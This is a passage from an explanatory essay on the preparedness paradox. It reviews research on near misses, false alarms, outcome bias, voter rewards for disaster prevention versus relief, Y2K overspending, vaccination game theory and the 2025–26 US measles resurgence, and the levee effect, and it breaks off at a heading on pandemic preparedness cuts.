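*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) argues that information about earlier near misses can wrongly lower people's sense of the risk. A hurricane that turns away doesn't make the next one weaker or the house any stronger. Professional experience doesn't seem to prevent this mistake, since both risk professionals and members of the public acted less protectively after a near miss, according to *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, a Newswise press release on the research.

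Near misses can make people either less or more cautious. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) tried to explain why, using scenarios about a hurricane, a cruise and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People can see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, which suggests that they or their defences are resilient, so they underestimate the danger and take more risk. They can also see it as a disaster that almost happened, which reminds them how vulnerable they were and encourages precautions. For example, a family is more likely to buy shutters after a storm drops a tree across an empty bed than after a storm misses the town altogether. In a later hurricane experiment, people who knew of a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who knew of none, or of one with obvious bad effects.

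These experiments only partly fit the preparedness paradox. Someone who sees an escape as proof of resilience may still think hurricanes are dangerous but trust her house too much, whereas in the paradox people give their defences too little credit. Both mistakes can stop her from buying shutters, but they need different corrections. She needs to hear about the house's weaknesses if she trusts it too much, or about what the storm would have done to an unprotected house if she thinks it was harmless.

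Showing people how close they came to a disaster may help them appreciate the precaution that prevented it. Suppose a town raises its sea wall, and a storm later brings the water a metre above the height of the old wall. The town could paint one line on the wall at the old height and another where the water stopped. The lines would show residents that they had come close to a flood, though researchers would need to test whether this changed anybody's mind.

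### False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond less to a warning when earlier warnings came to nothing. Researchers had found little evidence of it before Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties across the United States using data from 1986 onward. They found more casualties in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, that a tornado is more likely to kill people in an area with an above-average false-alarm rate.

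Deaths are a better measure of what matters than questionnaire answers, but a regression on casualties can't show whether people heard a siren and ignored it. Areas with many false alarms may also have storms that are harder to forecast and to escape, and a statistical model may not fully separate the effect of the false alarms from that of the storms.

However, a study of two hurricanes found no cry-wolf effect. In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the coast later that year. Dillon-Merrill recounts in *How near misses* that the researchers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found the needless evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran.

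Both findings could be correct. Dow and Cutter studied the aftermath of a single false alarm, while Simmons and Sutter compared places with different false alarm rates. People may forgive one false alarm but stop listening to warnings after many. Other research on tornado warnings has produced mixed results, and people don't all mean the same thing by a false alarm.

If forecasters raise the threshold for tornado warnings, they give fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes. The Christian Science Monitor reported that US forecasters had made this trade. With the same skill as before, they were issuing fewer false alarms but missing more storms and giving people less time to take cover. Simmons saw merit in the change despite these drawbacks.

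Tornadoes differ from the town's flood because sheltering in a basement can't stop a tornado, so the precaution can't be the reason that none came. Cry-wolf research can therefore show how people treat later warnings after deciding that an earlier one was wrong, but not how often they decide this about a correct warning that led people to prevent the disaster.

### Has anyone tested the paradox itself?

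In a direct test, researchers would tell people about a precaution and a disaster that did not happen. They would vary what people were told about whether the precaution had prevented the disaster, then ask how serious the threat had been and whether the precaution was worth taking. Very few studies seem to have done this.

Two of Baron and Hershey's experiments come closest, though they were looking for outcome bias. A woman has a 5% chance of having a cancer, and she and her doctor agree to treat it immediately only if the chance reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but would also give a false positive in 20% of healthy patients. Even a positive result would raise the chance of cancer only to about 17%, so the X-ray can't affect the treatment. Since it also has a cost and some danger, the doctor shouldn't order it. In the versions where he does, the result is negative. The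 students rated his decision from −30 to 30:

| Decision and outcome | Experiment 2 (41 students) | Experiment 4 (29 students) |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray, no cancer | 16.8 | 18.7 |
| X-ray, cancer missed | 11.2 | 13.4 |
| No X-ray, no cancer | −1.0 | −10.5 |
| No X-ray, cancer | −9.3 | −11.0 |

In both experiments, the students gave their highest rating to the version in which the woman had the X-ray and turned out to be healthy. They gave a negative score to the doctor who was right to skip it. These results suggest that people don't automatically look down on precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. The students made the opposite mistake to the preparedness paradox, because they gave credit to a precaution that had done no good.

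That is a useful warning against treating the paradox as universal, but a cancer scare is a special case. The students weren't paying for the X-ray, and its negative result gave the woman some reassurance. An X-ray also detects disease rather than preventing it. Taxpayers who had put up with years of construction on a sea wall might judge it less generously.

Other researchers have asked whether protection makes a threat seem less likely before anything happens. *The insurance effect* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Tykocinski asked train commuters to estimate their chances of medical misfortunes, such as needing surgery, over the next five years. Half of them were first asked whether they had medical insurance, and this reminder seemed to lower their estimates. If insurance can make illness seem less likely, a flood wall might do the same for floods. But *Magical thinking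 in predictions of negative events* followed the same procedure with Dutch psychology students and did not find the effect. The original commuters were Israeli, so differences between the two groups might explain the conflicting results, but the idea needs better evidence before anyone relies on it.

*Experience and Health-Related Behavior in Times of the Corona Crisis in Germany* drew on a survey of 570 people during the COVID-19 pandemic. From the third week, respondents reported taking fewer precautions and saw the pandemic as less severe and themselves as less vulnerable. They may have concluded from their own good health that the virus was mild, which would fit the paradox, but fatigue or an actual fall in infections could also explain the pattern. The researchers were studying why people comply with health advice, not whether people think earlier measures were necessary.

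The psychological explanation of the paradox is therefore still partly a guess. There is strong evidence that people judge decisions by their results, and weaker evidence that they misremember how likely an event seemed or relax after a lucky escape. It is plausible that protected people conclude there was no danger, and people certainly make that argument in public, but this central claim has almost no direct experimental support.

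### When results are fair evidence

People should still consider results when they judge a decision. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is useful when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. If all we know is that a space shuttle exploded, it is reasonable to suspect that somebody made a bad decision. Results are also useful when the people under review have reason to mislead their reviewers. If a contractor exaggerates how carefully he checked a wall, the reviewers can still see that it collapsed.

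A disaster is usually stronger evidence about a safety officer's competence than a year without one. Suppose a good officer has a 1% chance of a disaster each year and a poor one has a 5% chance. A disaster multiplies the odds that the officer is poor by five. A year without a disaster raises the odds that the officer is good by only about 4%, and ten such years raise them by about 50%. A town therefore has good reason to hold an inquiry after a disaster, but a single quiet year gives it almost no reason to promote the officer or abolish the job.

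People can also draw the wrong conclusion from an informative result. In Baron and Hershey's fifth experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for them both. A red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the proportion in the other. In one version, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck had fewer red cards, but staying made more sense after a red one.

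The classmate who lost both times had therefore chosen better than the one who won both times. Yet 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the winner choose for them, and one became less willing. Three became more willing to let the loser choose for them, and 12 became less willing. The students judged their classmates by the results, even though the first card was evidence about the deck.

Baron and Hershey suggest reviewing a decision that turned out badly from the decision-maker's viewpoint at the time. There is some evidence that this kind of exercise helps. Aiyer and colleagues cite research in which people showed less outcome bias after thinking about what the decision-makers had intended. The same review would be useful for a precaution that seems to have been unnecessary, but it depends on knowing what people believed beforehand. The researchers who studied Nixon's trips could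 tell that people misremembered their predictions only because they had the originals. A town can keep a similar record by writing down its estimate of the flood risk, and its reasons, before it raises the wall.

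## Who gets credit for prevention

The officials who raised the town's sea wall answer to voters. If residents think the wall was a waste, officials who want to keep their jobs have a reason to spend the money on something else next time. Whether the town builds another wall therefore depends partly on what officials expect voters and courts to punish. American elections seem to give officials little reason to build one. People in large organisations can face the opposite pressure, to buy more protection than anyone needs.

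### Relief won votes and preparedness did not

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with votes in about 3,000 American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control works. They checked whether the president's party did better in a county when the government had spent more there in the three years before the election. They controlled for disaster damage, the party's previous vote in the county, lasting differences between counties, and the national mood in each election year.

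By their estimate, raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per resident added about 0.77 percentage points to the party's share of the county's vote. Nationally, one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly below zero, and the margin of error rules out an effect anywhere near as large as that of relief.

The government's spending largely fit these results. From 1985 to 2004 it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Counties that had supported the president's party received more relief than others, but no more preparedness spending. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told Healy and Malhotra that the focus on relief had grown partly because critics had concentrated on failures to help victims after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew.

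The reason voters behaved this way is less clear. Even projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes, so uncertainty about which president to thank for a long project doesn't seem to explain it. Larger projects won no more votes than small ones. Voters didn't seem especially forgetful either, since spending in the last year before an election had much the same effect as spending over all three years.

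One explanation with some support is that voters may have ignored public works in general, whether the works came before or after a disaster. Relief won votes only when it went to individuals, such as a cheque to a farmer. Relief that went to a whole community, such as debris clearance, had no detectable effect. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data can't show how people would vote after receiving a grant for storm shutters.

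Healy and Malhotra also suggest that voters give little credit for preparations because they can't see what a disaster would have done without them. The preparedness paradox relies on the same explanation, but Healy and Malhotra did not test it. They found that voters did not reward preparedness, as the paradox would predict, though other explanations predict this too.

### Where the $15 figure comes from

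Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic because they estimate that $1 of preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. They reached the figure in five steps:

1. When a county received 1% more preparedness money over two election cycles, its disaster damage in the next cycle was about 0.105% lower.
2. Damage across the country averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so 1% more preparedness would prevent about $49.4 million of it.
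3. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1% more would cost $6.7 million.
4. Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives $7.37 of damage prevented per dollar in a single cycle.
5. The protection lasts into later cycles, but it wears out by an assumed 6% a year, and an assumed interest rate of 4% makes later savings worth less. Over four years these rates come to 26% and 17%, so the total for all future cycles is 7.37 / (1.26 × 1.17 − 1), or about $15.

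The first step assumes that the preparations caused damage to fall. Counties tend to receive more of this money after a bad disaster, and a quieter spell usually follows a bad one anyway. Healy and Malhotra adjusted for earlier damage, which reduced the estimated effect from 0.134% to about 0.105%, but counties that prepared more could have differed in other ways.

The second step probably makes the figure too high because it applies the percentage to all the damage in the country, although preparedness spending was above zero in only 35% of the county records. A 1% increase adds no money in a county that spent nothing, so it can't reduce the damage there. But the estimate counts only damage to property and crops, and including the deaths and injuries that preparations prevented would raise it.

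The rate of wear in the last step comes from research on the physical capital of American manufacturers. A levee might wear out more slowly than a factory machine, and the benefit of a training course might fade faster. Even if every other assumption is right, the statistical uncertainty in the 0.105% gives a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27.

The $15 is also an average over past projects. A government that does the most urgent work first will save less with each additional dollar, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge. The estimate is good evidence that the United States was spending too little on preparedness, since even $3 saved per dollar spent would be a good return, but it doesn't show whether a particular town's wall is worth building.

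### Voters say they want prevention

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) challenges the idea that voters don't care about prevention. The researchers surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. Neither sample was random, though the researchers weighted the answers. In 2021, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and only 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Before the survey had mentioned either idea, 30% of people brought up prevention and 33% brought up relief. In 2023, most people again put prevention first, although support for spending more on it had slipped.

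The researchers also described imaginary governors seeking re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, while others had declined to. Spending more on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief.

These answers may be too favourable to prevention because of how the survey described it. Gilens and colleagues told people that disaster prevention is when the government "spends ahead to prevent a future disaster". That wording implies the spending will work. A taxpayer looking at a half-built sea wall can't be sure of that, and doubt about whether the wall is needed is a large part of the problem.

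Bechtel and Mannino (*Ready When the Big One Comes?*, 2021) used the more modest phrase "preparing for disasters" and asked Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median person gave 48% to preparedness, with a margin of error small enough to exclude an even split. Bechtel and Mannino present this as a preference for investing less than half. Gilens and colleagues read it as strong support, and compared with actual policy, it is. By Bechtel and Mannino's count, the federal government had been spending about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness, so preparedness received about 3% of the total.

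Still, the 48% seems low given the 69%, because one might expect people who put prevention first to give it more than half of the money. The difference in wording and the pandemic, which came between the two surveys, could each explain some of the gap. People may also think that prevention matters more but that relief costs more.

Bechtel and Mannino told a third of their 2,618 participants that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. Even with such a dramatic example, this group gave only about $5 million more to preparedness than the $44 million average among people who received no extra information. People who had lived through disasters were not clearly more willing to invest in preparedness than people who had not.

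To test whether people's votes match their survey answers, Gilens and colleagues looked for state ballot measures from 1990 to 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. They found twelve. State legislatures had put eleven of these to voters at general elections, and nine of the eleven (82%) passed, compared with 75% of all measures put to voters this way over a similar period. One more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%, so the results show that voters will often approve spending on prevention when asked directly, but not that they prefer it to other public spending.

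Politicians also choose when to ask voters to pay for prevention. In 2006, Californians approved $4.1 billion for flood control with 64% of the vote. According to Healy and Malhotra, experts had already called the state's levees a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after the country had seen levees fail during Hurricane Katrina.

Some evidence from congressional elections is less encouraging. Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini found in *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability* that members whose districts had been hit by a hurricane became more likely to support environmental regulation, and that this hurt them in later elections. Climate regulation divides the parties much more than levees do, so building levees might not hurt a politician as much.

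### How prevention can be popular and still win no votes

Voters can't reward a project they have never heard of. Gilens and colleagues told people exactly what each governor had done, but most voters in Healy and Malhotra's data probably knew nothing about the flood works in their county. Suppose hearing about a governor's levee is 3.3 times as likely to win a person's vote as hearing about a relief payment. If one voter in fifty hears about the levee and half hear about the relief, the relief will still win the governor more than seven times as many votes.

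Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they couldn't properly test whether publicity helps governments get credit for prevention. But they describe a FEMA programme, Project Impact, that made prevention easier to notice. In the late 1990s it gave grants to 57 communities and involved local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in the counties that took part than in other counties. FEMA did not choose the communities at random, so something else may explain the difference, but it is what we would expect if publicity matters.

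Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. For *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed state legislators and the public, and found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. As Gilens and colleagues recount the study, people who saw figures for their own state wanted it to spend about six times as much on both, while legislators believed their constituents cared more about relief. A legislator who believes this has little reason to publicise a levee. Voters who don't hear about the levee don't reward it, which seems to confirm the legislator's belief.

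Correcting legislators' beliefs about what voters want might not be enough. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, reports that legislators respond to what they think voters want but remain more willing to spend on relief. They may be right that relief wins more votes, even if they are wrong about what constituents want, and anyone seeking re-election will care more about the votes.

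### When voters have reason to be suspicious

Informed voters might still withhold credit. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which voters are fully rational but don't know what motivates their politicians. They are certain that politicians spend less on prevention than would be good for voters, yet they re-elect them at very high rates.

Suspicion of spending on prevention can be rational because the money is easy to misuse. A governor can hand a flood contract to a friend, and in a dry year a useless wall looks the same as a useful one. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 80 out of 100 governors are honest and propose a large flood project only when their state needs one, which is 10% of the time. The other 20 are corrupt and propose one 80% of the time, whether or not the state needs it.

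| | Propose a project | Propose nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Honest governors | 8 | 72 |
| Corrupt governors | 16 | 4 |

Two-thirds of the governors who propose a project are corrupt, compared with about 5% of those who propose nothing. Voters who can't judge the projects themselves are therefore better off re-electing the governors who spend nothing. An honest governor can work this out too, and may drop a project that the state badly needs.

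More publicity wouldn't help in this example, because the voters already know about the spending. They need somebody they trust, such as an independent engineer, to tell them whether the wall is necessary. The governor should advertise prevention if voters never hear about it, but advertising a project that nobody has checked could lose votes if voters are already suspicious.

Gilens and colleagues found little sign of such suspicion. The people they surveyed did not think the risk of misused funds was an especially good reason to favour relief over prevention. The researchers also point out that Americans support defence spending, which is just as hard to monitor. But the respondents were judging prevention in general, whereas the voters in the model have to judge a particular wall and contractor.

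In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, Nicholas Short, one of the researchers, tells officials to feel "emboldened." He thinks a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, both parties support the project, and officials explain why it is needed. This is sensible advice, but the voters Gailmard and Patty describe have no way to tell whether the first condition is met.

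### When too much precaution is the safe choice

*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) describes people who had reason to spend too much on prevention. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, and engineers feared that they would fail when 1999 became 2000. Organisations could check and repair everything in advance, or repair only the few systems they couldn't do without and fix the rest if they broke, a policy known as "fix on failure". Quiggin, an Australian economist, believes that most of the money spent specifically on the problem was wasted. That claim depends on evidence about what happened to those who did less, but his account of the incentives is useful even if he is wrong.

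A manager who chose to fix systems only after they failed could expect only modest thanks if all went well. If a system broke down in January 2000, colleagues might blame the manager even if the date change hadn't caused the failure. A manager who repaired everything in advance had much less to fear. If nothing broke, the manager could say the repairs had worked, and the lack of failures could not prove otherwise. If something did break, nobody could accuse the manager of ignoring the warnings.

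The best choice for the manager can therefore be a bad one for the firm. Suppose a full repair costs the firm 100 and prevents an expected loss of only 20. Skipping it would leave the firm 80 better off on average. The manager would get a bonus of 1 for skipping it, but would also face a 5% chance of being dismissed and losing 50, an average loss of 2.5. A manager who cares mainly about keeping the job will order the repair.

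Quiggin argues that lawsuits made this worse, especially in the United States, where jurors have little sympathy for organisations that knowingly accept a small risk. The Year 2000 problem was easy for jurors to understand, and most systems could be completely repaired at a price. A firm that skipped the repair and whose systems then broke down would almost certainly have lost in court, but nobody sued the firms that had spent too much.

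Quiggin adds that countries without the same tradition of litigation, such as Italy, did less about the problem. But he acknowledges that warnings also spread faster among English-speaking countries because they shared a language, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to litigation. Quiggin was not a neutral observer, since he had argued in newspaper columns before 2000 that the danger was exaggerated. He also infers what managers feared from the incentives they faced.

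Quiggin argues more generally that scepticism benefits people other than the sceptic. A sceptic inside a company saves it a great deal of money if right, but personally takes much of the blame if wrong. Too few people will therefore speak up, even when many have private doubts. Consultants who sold repairs had an obvious interest in the alarm, but Quiggin thinks they amplified an existing concern.

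The same incentives discouraged anyone from checking afterwards. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion on the problem, but the official report was only 17 pages long and didn't compare costs with benefits. Quiggin recommends proper evaluations after the event and suggests appointing a devil's advocate to argue against a consensus. He doubts that either measure would have prevented the overspending, but thinks they might have reduced it.

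### Which incentive is stronger

Officials are likely to spend too little on prevention when few people notice the work and nobody would trace a later disaster to their decision to skip it. A county levee usually fits this description. Its cost appears in this year's budget, but the flood may not come for fifteen years. By then the official will probably have left, and residents will be complaining about the storm or how slowly relief arrived.

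Overspending is more likely when everybody knows about the threat, someone else is paying, and a failure could easily be traced to a named person or firm. The Year 2000 problem had all these features, and most of the people in charge would still be in their jobs when the deadline arrived.

Elected officials can face this second kind of pressure too. Healy and Malhotra note that the American government invested heavily in airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and suggest that it may have invested too much because voters could see the results. Requiring locked cockpit doors would have won Taleb's imaginary legislator few votes on 10 September, but would have been popular a month later. Voters punish neglect of a danger they are already thinking about, so a government can easily spend too much on preventing a repeat of the last disaster and too little on other dangers.

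The two pressures can exist in the same hospital. A doctor who fears being sued over a missed tumour may order a scan that the patient doesn't need, while the hospital has no masks in storage for a pandemic, a shortage that nobody is likely to sue over.

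## What happens when a successful protection is weakened

When a sea wall prevents floods, flooding can come to seem like less of a threat, and the town may decide the wall is a waste of money and stop repairing it. At first nothing happens, which seems to confirm that the wall was unnecessary. Then a storm sends water through a gap in the wall and floods the town.

Vaccination is a good example for studying this loop because health agencies track both vaccination rates and disease cases every year. Vaccination programs must also continue constantly, since every new generation of children starts out unprotected.

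### How much vaccination stops measles

In a population with no immunity, one person with measles infects R0 others on average. If a share p of the population is immune, that person infects only R0(1 − p). An outbreak dies out when this number is below 1, which happens when p is above

1 − 1/R0

*Vaccination Coverage for Routine Vaccines and Herd Immunity Levels against Measles* puts the herd-immunity threshold for measles at 91.7% if R0 is 12 and 93.3% if R0 is 15. If R0 is 18, the top of the traditional range, the threshold is 94.4%.

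Coverage has to be a little higher than the threshold because the vaccine sometimes fails. Two doses of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine are 97% effective (US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention [CDC], 2026). Dividing the threshold by 0.97 gives a required coverage of 94.5% to 97.4%, close to the usual target of 95%.

The threshold for a particular place is less certain than these decimals suggest. *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings* used 172 surveys from 57 countries, and fewer than 13% of the surveys gave a central estimate of R0 between 12 and 18.

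### The vaccination game

In *Vaccination and the theory of games* (2004), Bauch and Earn asked whether parents who consider only their own child would vaccinate enough to reach the threshold. Each parent weighs the risk of the vaccine, real or imagined, against the risk of leaving the child unvaccinated. The second risk falls as other parents vaccinate, because their children no longer spread the disease. This is spillover, protection that reaches people who took no precautions.

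Let v be the harm a parent expects from the vaccine, divided by the harm expected from a case of measles. Vaccinating is the better choice when an unvaccinated child's chance of ever catching measles is greater than v. In a simple model with a perfect vaccine, that chance is

1 − 1/(R0(1 − p))

It falls to zero when coverage reaches the herd-immunity threshold. Parents who think the vaccine carries any risk at all therefore have a selfish reason to skip it before then. Uptake settles where the chance of infection equals v:

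p = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − v))

At this point no parent can do better by switching, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. If R0 is 15, the threshold is 93.3% and uptake settles as follows:

| Vaccine's expected harm relative to measles (v) | Uptake |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 93.27% |
| 0.1 | 92.6% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% |
| 0.9 | 33.3% |

Uptake is always below the threshold needed to eliminate measles, but the shortfall is tiny when parents are well informed. If they think the vaccine is a hundredth as dangerous as measles, uptake is less than a tenth of a percentage point too low. Selfishness alone can keep the disease from dying out completely, but a large fall in uptake requires parents to overestimate the danger of the vaccine or underestimate the danger of measles.

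The preparedness paradox is one way to make the second mistake. Parents who have never seen a case may conclude that measles was always mild, which raises v even though the vaccine hasn't changed. A free rider doesn't have to be mistaken about anything. She can know that measles is dangerous and correctly judge that her son is unlikely to catch it while everyone else vaccinates. Since she already knows the danger, telling her how many children measles used to kill won't change her mind.

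The game also underestimates how well voluntary vaccination can work. Perisic and Bauch (2009) note in *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination* that under such models voluntary vaccination should rarely or never eradicate a disease, yet the world eradicated smallpox even though many places had voluntary policies. People may get vaccinated when someone they know falls ill, which can contain an outbreak before it spreads. Many parents also vaccinate their children because a doctor advises it, a school requires it or they want to protect other people's children. These influences can outweigh the incentive to skip vaccination that the game describes.

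### Two vaccine scares in England and Wales

*Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold* (Bauch and Bhattacharyya, 2012) tested a version of the loop on real records. Newspapers began reporting alleged dangers of the whooping cough vaccine in 1974 and of MMR in 1998. After each scare, vaccination coverage fell for four or five years and then recovered. Large outbreaks of whooping cough followed the first fall. MMR coverage fell much less and the outbreaks were smaller, but by 2008 measles was spreading continuously again.

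Their model assumes that parents copy each other and pay attention to the disease:

dx/dt = κx(1 − x)(L − ω)

Here x is the share of parents who vaccinate, L is the number of reported cases, ω is the perceived risk of the vaccine on the same scale, and κ sets how fast people change their minds. Vaccinating spreads from parent to parent while L is above ω, but refusing spreads once the disease becomes rare and L drops below ω.

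Bauch and Bhattacharyya compared this model with versions that left out the copying, the response to disease, or both. They tried each version with five assumptions about how fear of the vaccine rose and faded. The full model usually explained coverage best. The exception was a version with no response to disease, in which fear rose gradually, levelled off and gradually faded. Parents may therefore have returned to vaccination because children were falling ill, or because the scare wore off.

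The whooping cough forecasts are some evidence for the first explanation. When the researchers fitted the model to data up to 1977, it predicted later years badly. After they added data from 1978, the year of the first large peak, it predicted coverage and outbreaks fairly well for the next ten years.

### Measles in the United States in 2025 and 2026

The United States eliminated measles in 2000, meaning that the virus no longer spread continuously within the country. In the 2019–20 school year, 95.2% of kindergartners had received the MMR vaccine. By 2024–25 this had fallen to 92.5%, according to the CDC, leaving about 286,000 kindergartners at risk. The share who had not received the vaccine rose by more than half, from 4.8% to 7.5%. With a vaccine that is 97% effective, 92.5% coverage makes only about 90% of children immune, which is below the herd immunity threshold even if R0 is 12.

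| Year | Confirmed US measles cases |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,274 |
| 2020 | 13 |
| 2021 | 49 |
| 2022 | 121 |
| 2023 | 59 |
| 2024 | 285 |
| 2025 | 2,289 |
| 2026, to 3 December | 6,943 |

The 2026 figure comes from Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026), which reports CDC data. It is the highest annual total since 1991, and 775 patients went to hospital. The CDC counted three deaths in 2025 and 12 so far in 2026. On 17 November, the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the United States' measles elimination status, as Parkinson (2026) reports in *Measles Update*.

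State figures add up to at least 15 measles deaths in 2026, according to the Reuters story *US CDC reports 12 measles-related deaths in 2026, Wisconsin records fourth fatality* (2026). The CDC's total differs from the states' partly because the agency switched during the year from state reports to national mortality data. In The Straits Times' *US CDC reports nine measles-related deaths in 2026* (2026), a health department spokesperson said officials check that measles was the underlying cause before they add a death.

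Canada has had a resurgence too. With about an eighth of the US population, it had more than 5,000 cases and two deaths in 2025, and it lost its elimination status a year before the United States did.

### Why fewer parents vaccinated

Falling measles vaccination fits the preparedness paradox only when parents skip the vaccine because its success has made measles seem trivial. Parents can also skip it for other reasons. Some believe the false claim that MMR causes autism, though they may fear measles as much as anyone. Others distrust health officials and may reject whatever they say about the vaccine or the disease. Some families want the vaccine but live hours from a clinic.

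The timing suggests that complacency isn't the whole explanation. Measles had been rare in the United States for two decades by 2019–20, yet vaccination coverage was still above 95%. Coverage began to fall around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many families missed routine check-ups and vaccines became a bitter political issue.

Reuters reports that vaccine hesitancy grew under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines. That may have affected uptake since he took office in February 2025, but most of the fall to 92.5% had happened by then.

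These causes can also reinforce each other. A rumour about side effects is less persuasive to a parent whose neighbour's child is in hospital with measles. A successful vaccine makes such cases rare, which can leave parents more open to misinformation, even if the vaccine's success did not produce the misinformation.

One way to separate the causes is to see what brings people back. An outbreak should persuade complacent parents, but it doesn't make clinics easier to reach. During New Mexico's outbreak of 99 cases in 2025, MMR uptake rose by 55%, according to CIDRAP's *As US measles cases top 1,300, report details last year's outbreak* (2026). Fear of measles probably contributed, but health officials were also running a response, so some parents may have come because the vaccine was easier to get or because somebody had answered their questions.

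Distrust may be harder to reverse. Bauch and Earn concluded that after a vaccine scare, restoring the old level of coverage is relatively difficult, even when people come to see the vaccine as much safer.

### The levee effect

Flood protection can lead to disaster even if nobody weakens it, because people may respond by building on the flood plain. The American geographer Gilbert White warned of this kind of risk compensation in the 1940s, and researchers now call it the levee effect, or sometimes the levee paradox.

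Suppose a town has $10 million of property on a flood plain, and a flood destroys all of it once every ten years. The average loss is $1 million a year. A new levee cuts the frequency to once a century, so people feel safe and build until the property is worth $150 million. The average loss rises to $1.5 million a year. The levee may still have been worthwhile, because people gained homes and businesses on land they couldn't otherwise have used.

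*Flood levee influences on community preparedness* (Gissing, Van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2018) examined whether a levee built in 2005 had made businesses less prepared for floods in Lismore, a flood-prone town in New South Wales. The levee was only high enough to hold back a flood of the size expected about once in ten years. In 2002, 97% of 73 businesses surveyed had a flood plan. In 2016 and 2017, 80% of 50 businesses surveyed had one, and about a third thought preparing was less important than before the levee was built. Floodwater came over the levee in March 2017, and by August one in six businesses had reportedly not reopened.

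The two surveys used different methods, and 16 years without a flood in the town centre could have made people careless even without a levee. There was also little sign of a building boom. The council was encouraging development but did not link this to the levee, and businesses showed limited interest in investing.

*Living behind the Launceston levee* (2022), a larger survey in Tasmania, reports that 63% of 540 respondents overestimated how large a flood their levees could hold back, and only 11% had a written emergency plan. But those who overestimated the levees were not significantly less likely to have a plan or flood insurance, so there is no clear evidence that false confidence was why people failed to prepare.

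The preparedness paradox should lead residents to object to paying for a levee's upkeep, because they think the river was never dangerous. Under the levee effect, residents trust the levee too much, so they should be happy to pay for it and may demand a higher one after each flood, a cycle that Gissing and colleagues describe.

### What a withdrawal can reveal

When a protection weakens and the threat returns, people can see some of what the protection had been preventing. About 97% of Americans who caught measles in 2026 were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status. Most Americans are vaccinated, so if the vaccine did nothing, most cases would be among vaccinated people. This is far better evidence of the vaccine's effect than a year with no measles, though the comparison is imperfect because some people of unknown status had probably been vaccinated and outbreaks cluster in communities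 that differ in other ways.

But the 12 deaths don't show how many people would die without the vaccine. Coverage among kindergartners fell by less than three percentage points, and most people are still immune. The CDC estimates that before the vaccine, measles killed 400 to 500 Americans a year and put about 48,000 in hospital. Modern hospitals would save some of those patients, but the population is also much larger now. Using the 2026 deaths to judge how dangerous measles is would repeat the original mistake, because most of the protection is still in place.

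Evidence of the harm can also appear late. Coverage had been falling for several years by 2023, yet the country had only 59 cases that year, far fewer than in 2019. Travel restrictions during the pandemic had probably kept the virus out for part of that time, while unprotected children were starting school every year. A critic of the vaccine could have cited the low count as proof that lower coverage was harmless. More recently, measles has become more common abroad, so travellers bring it in more often, and some of the rise since 2023 would have happened even at the old level of coverage.

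In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the US Supreme Court ended federal checks on voting-law changes in places with a history of discrimination. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, compared this to "throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet". Sometimes, though, a protection is no longer needed. Countries ended routine smallpox vaccination after the disease was gone, and it has not returned. They had first searched for remaining cases, rather than assuming the disease was gone because vaccinated people stayed healthy.

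### Recent cuts to pandemic preparedness

The United States has recently cut back several defences against pandemics, but the official reasons did not match the preparedness paradox.

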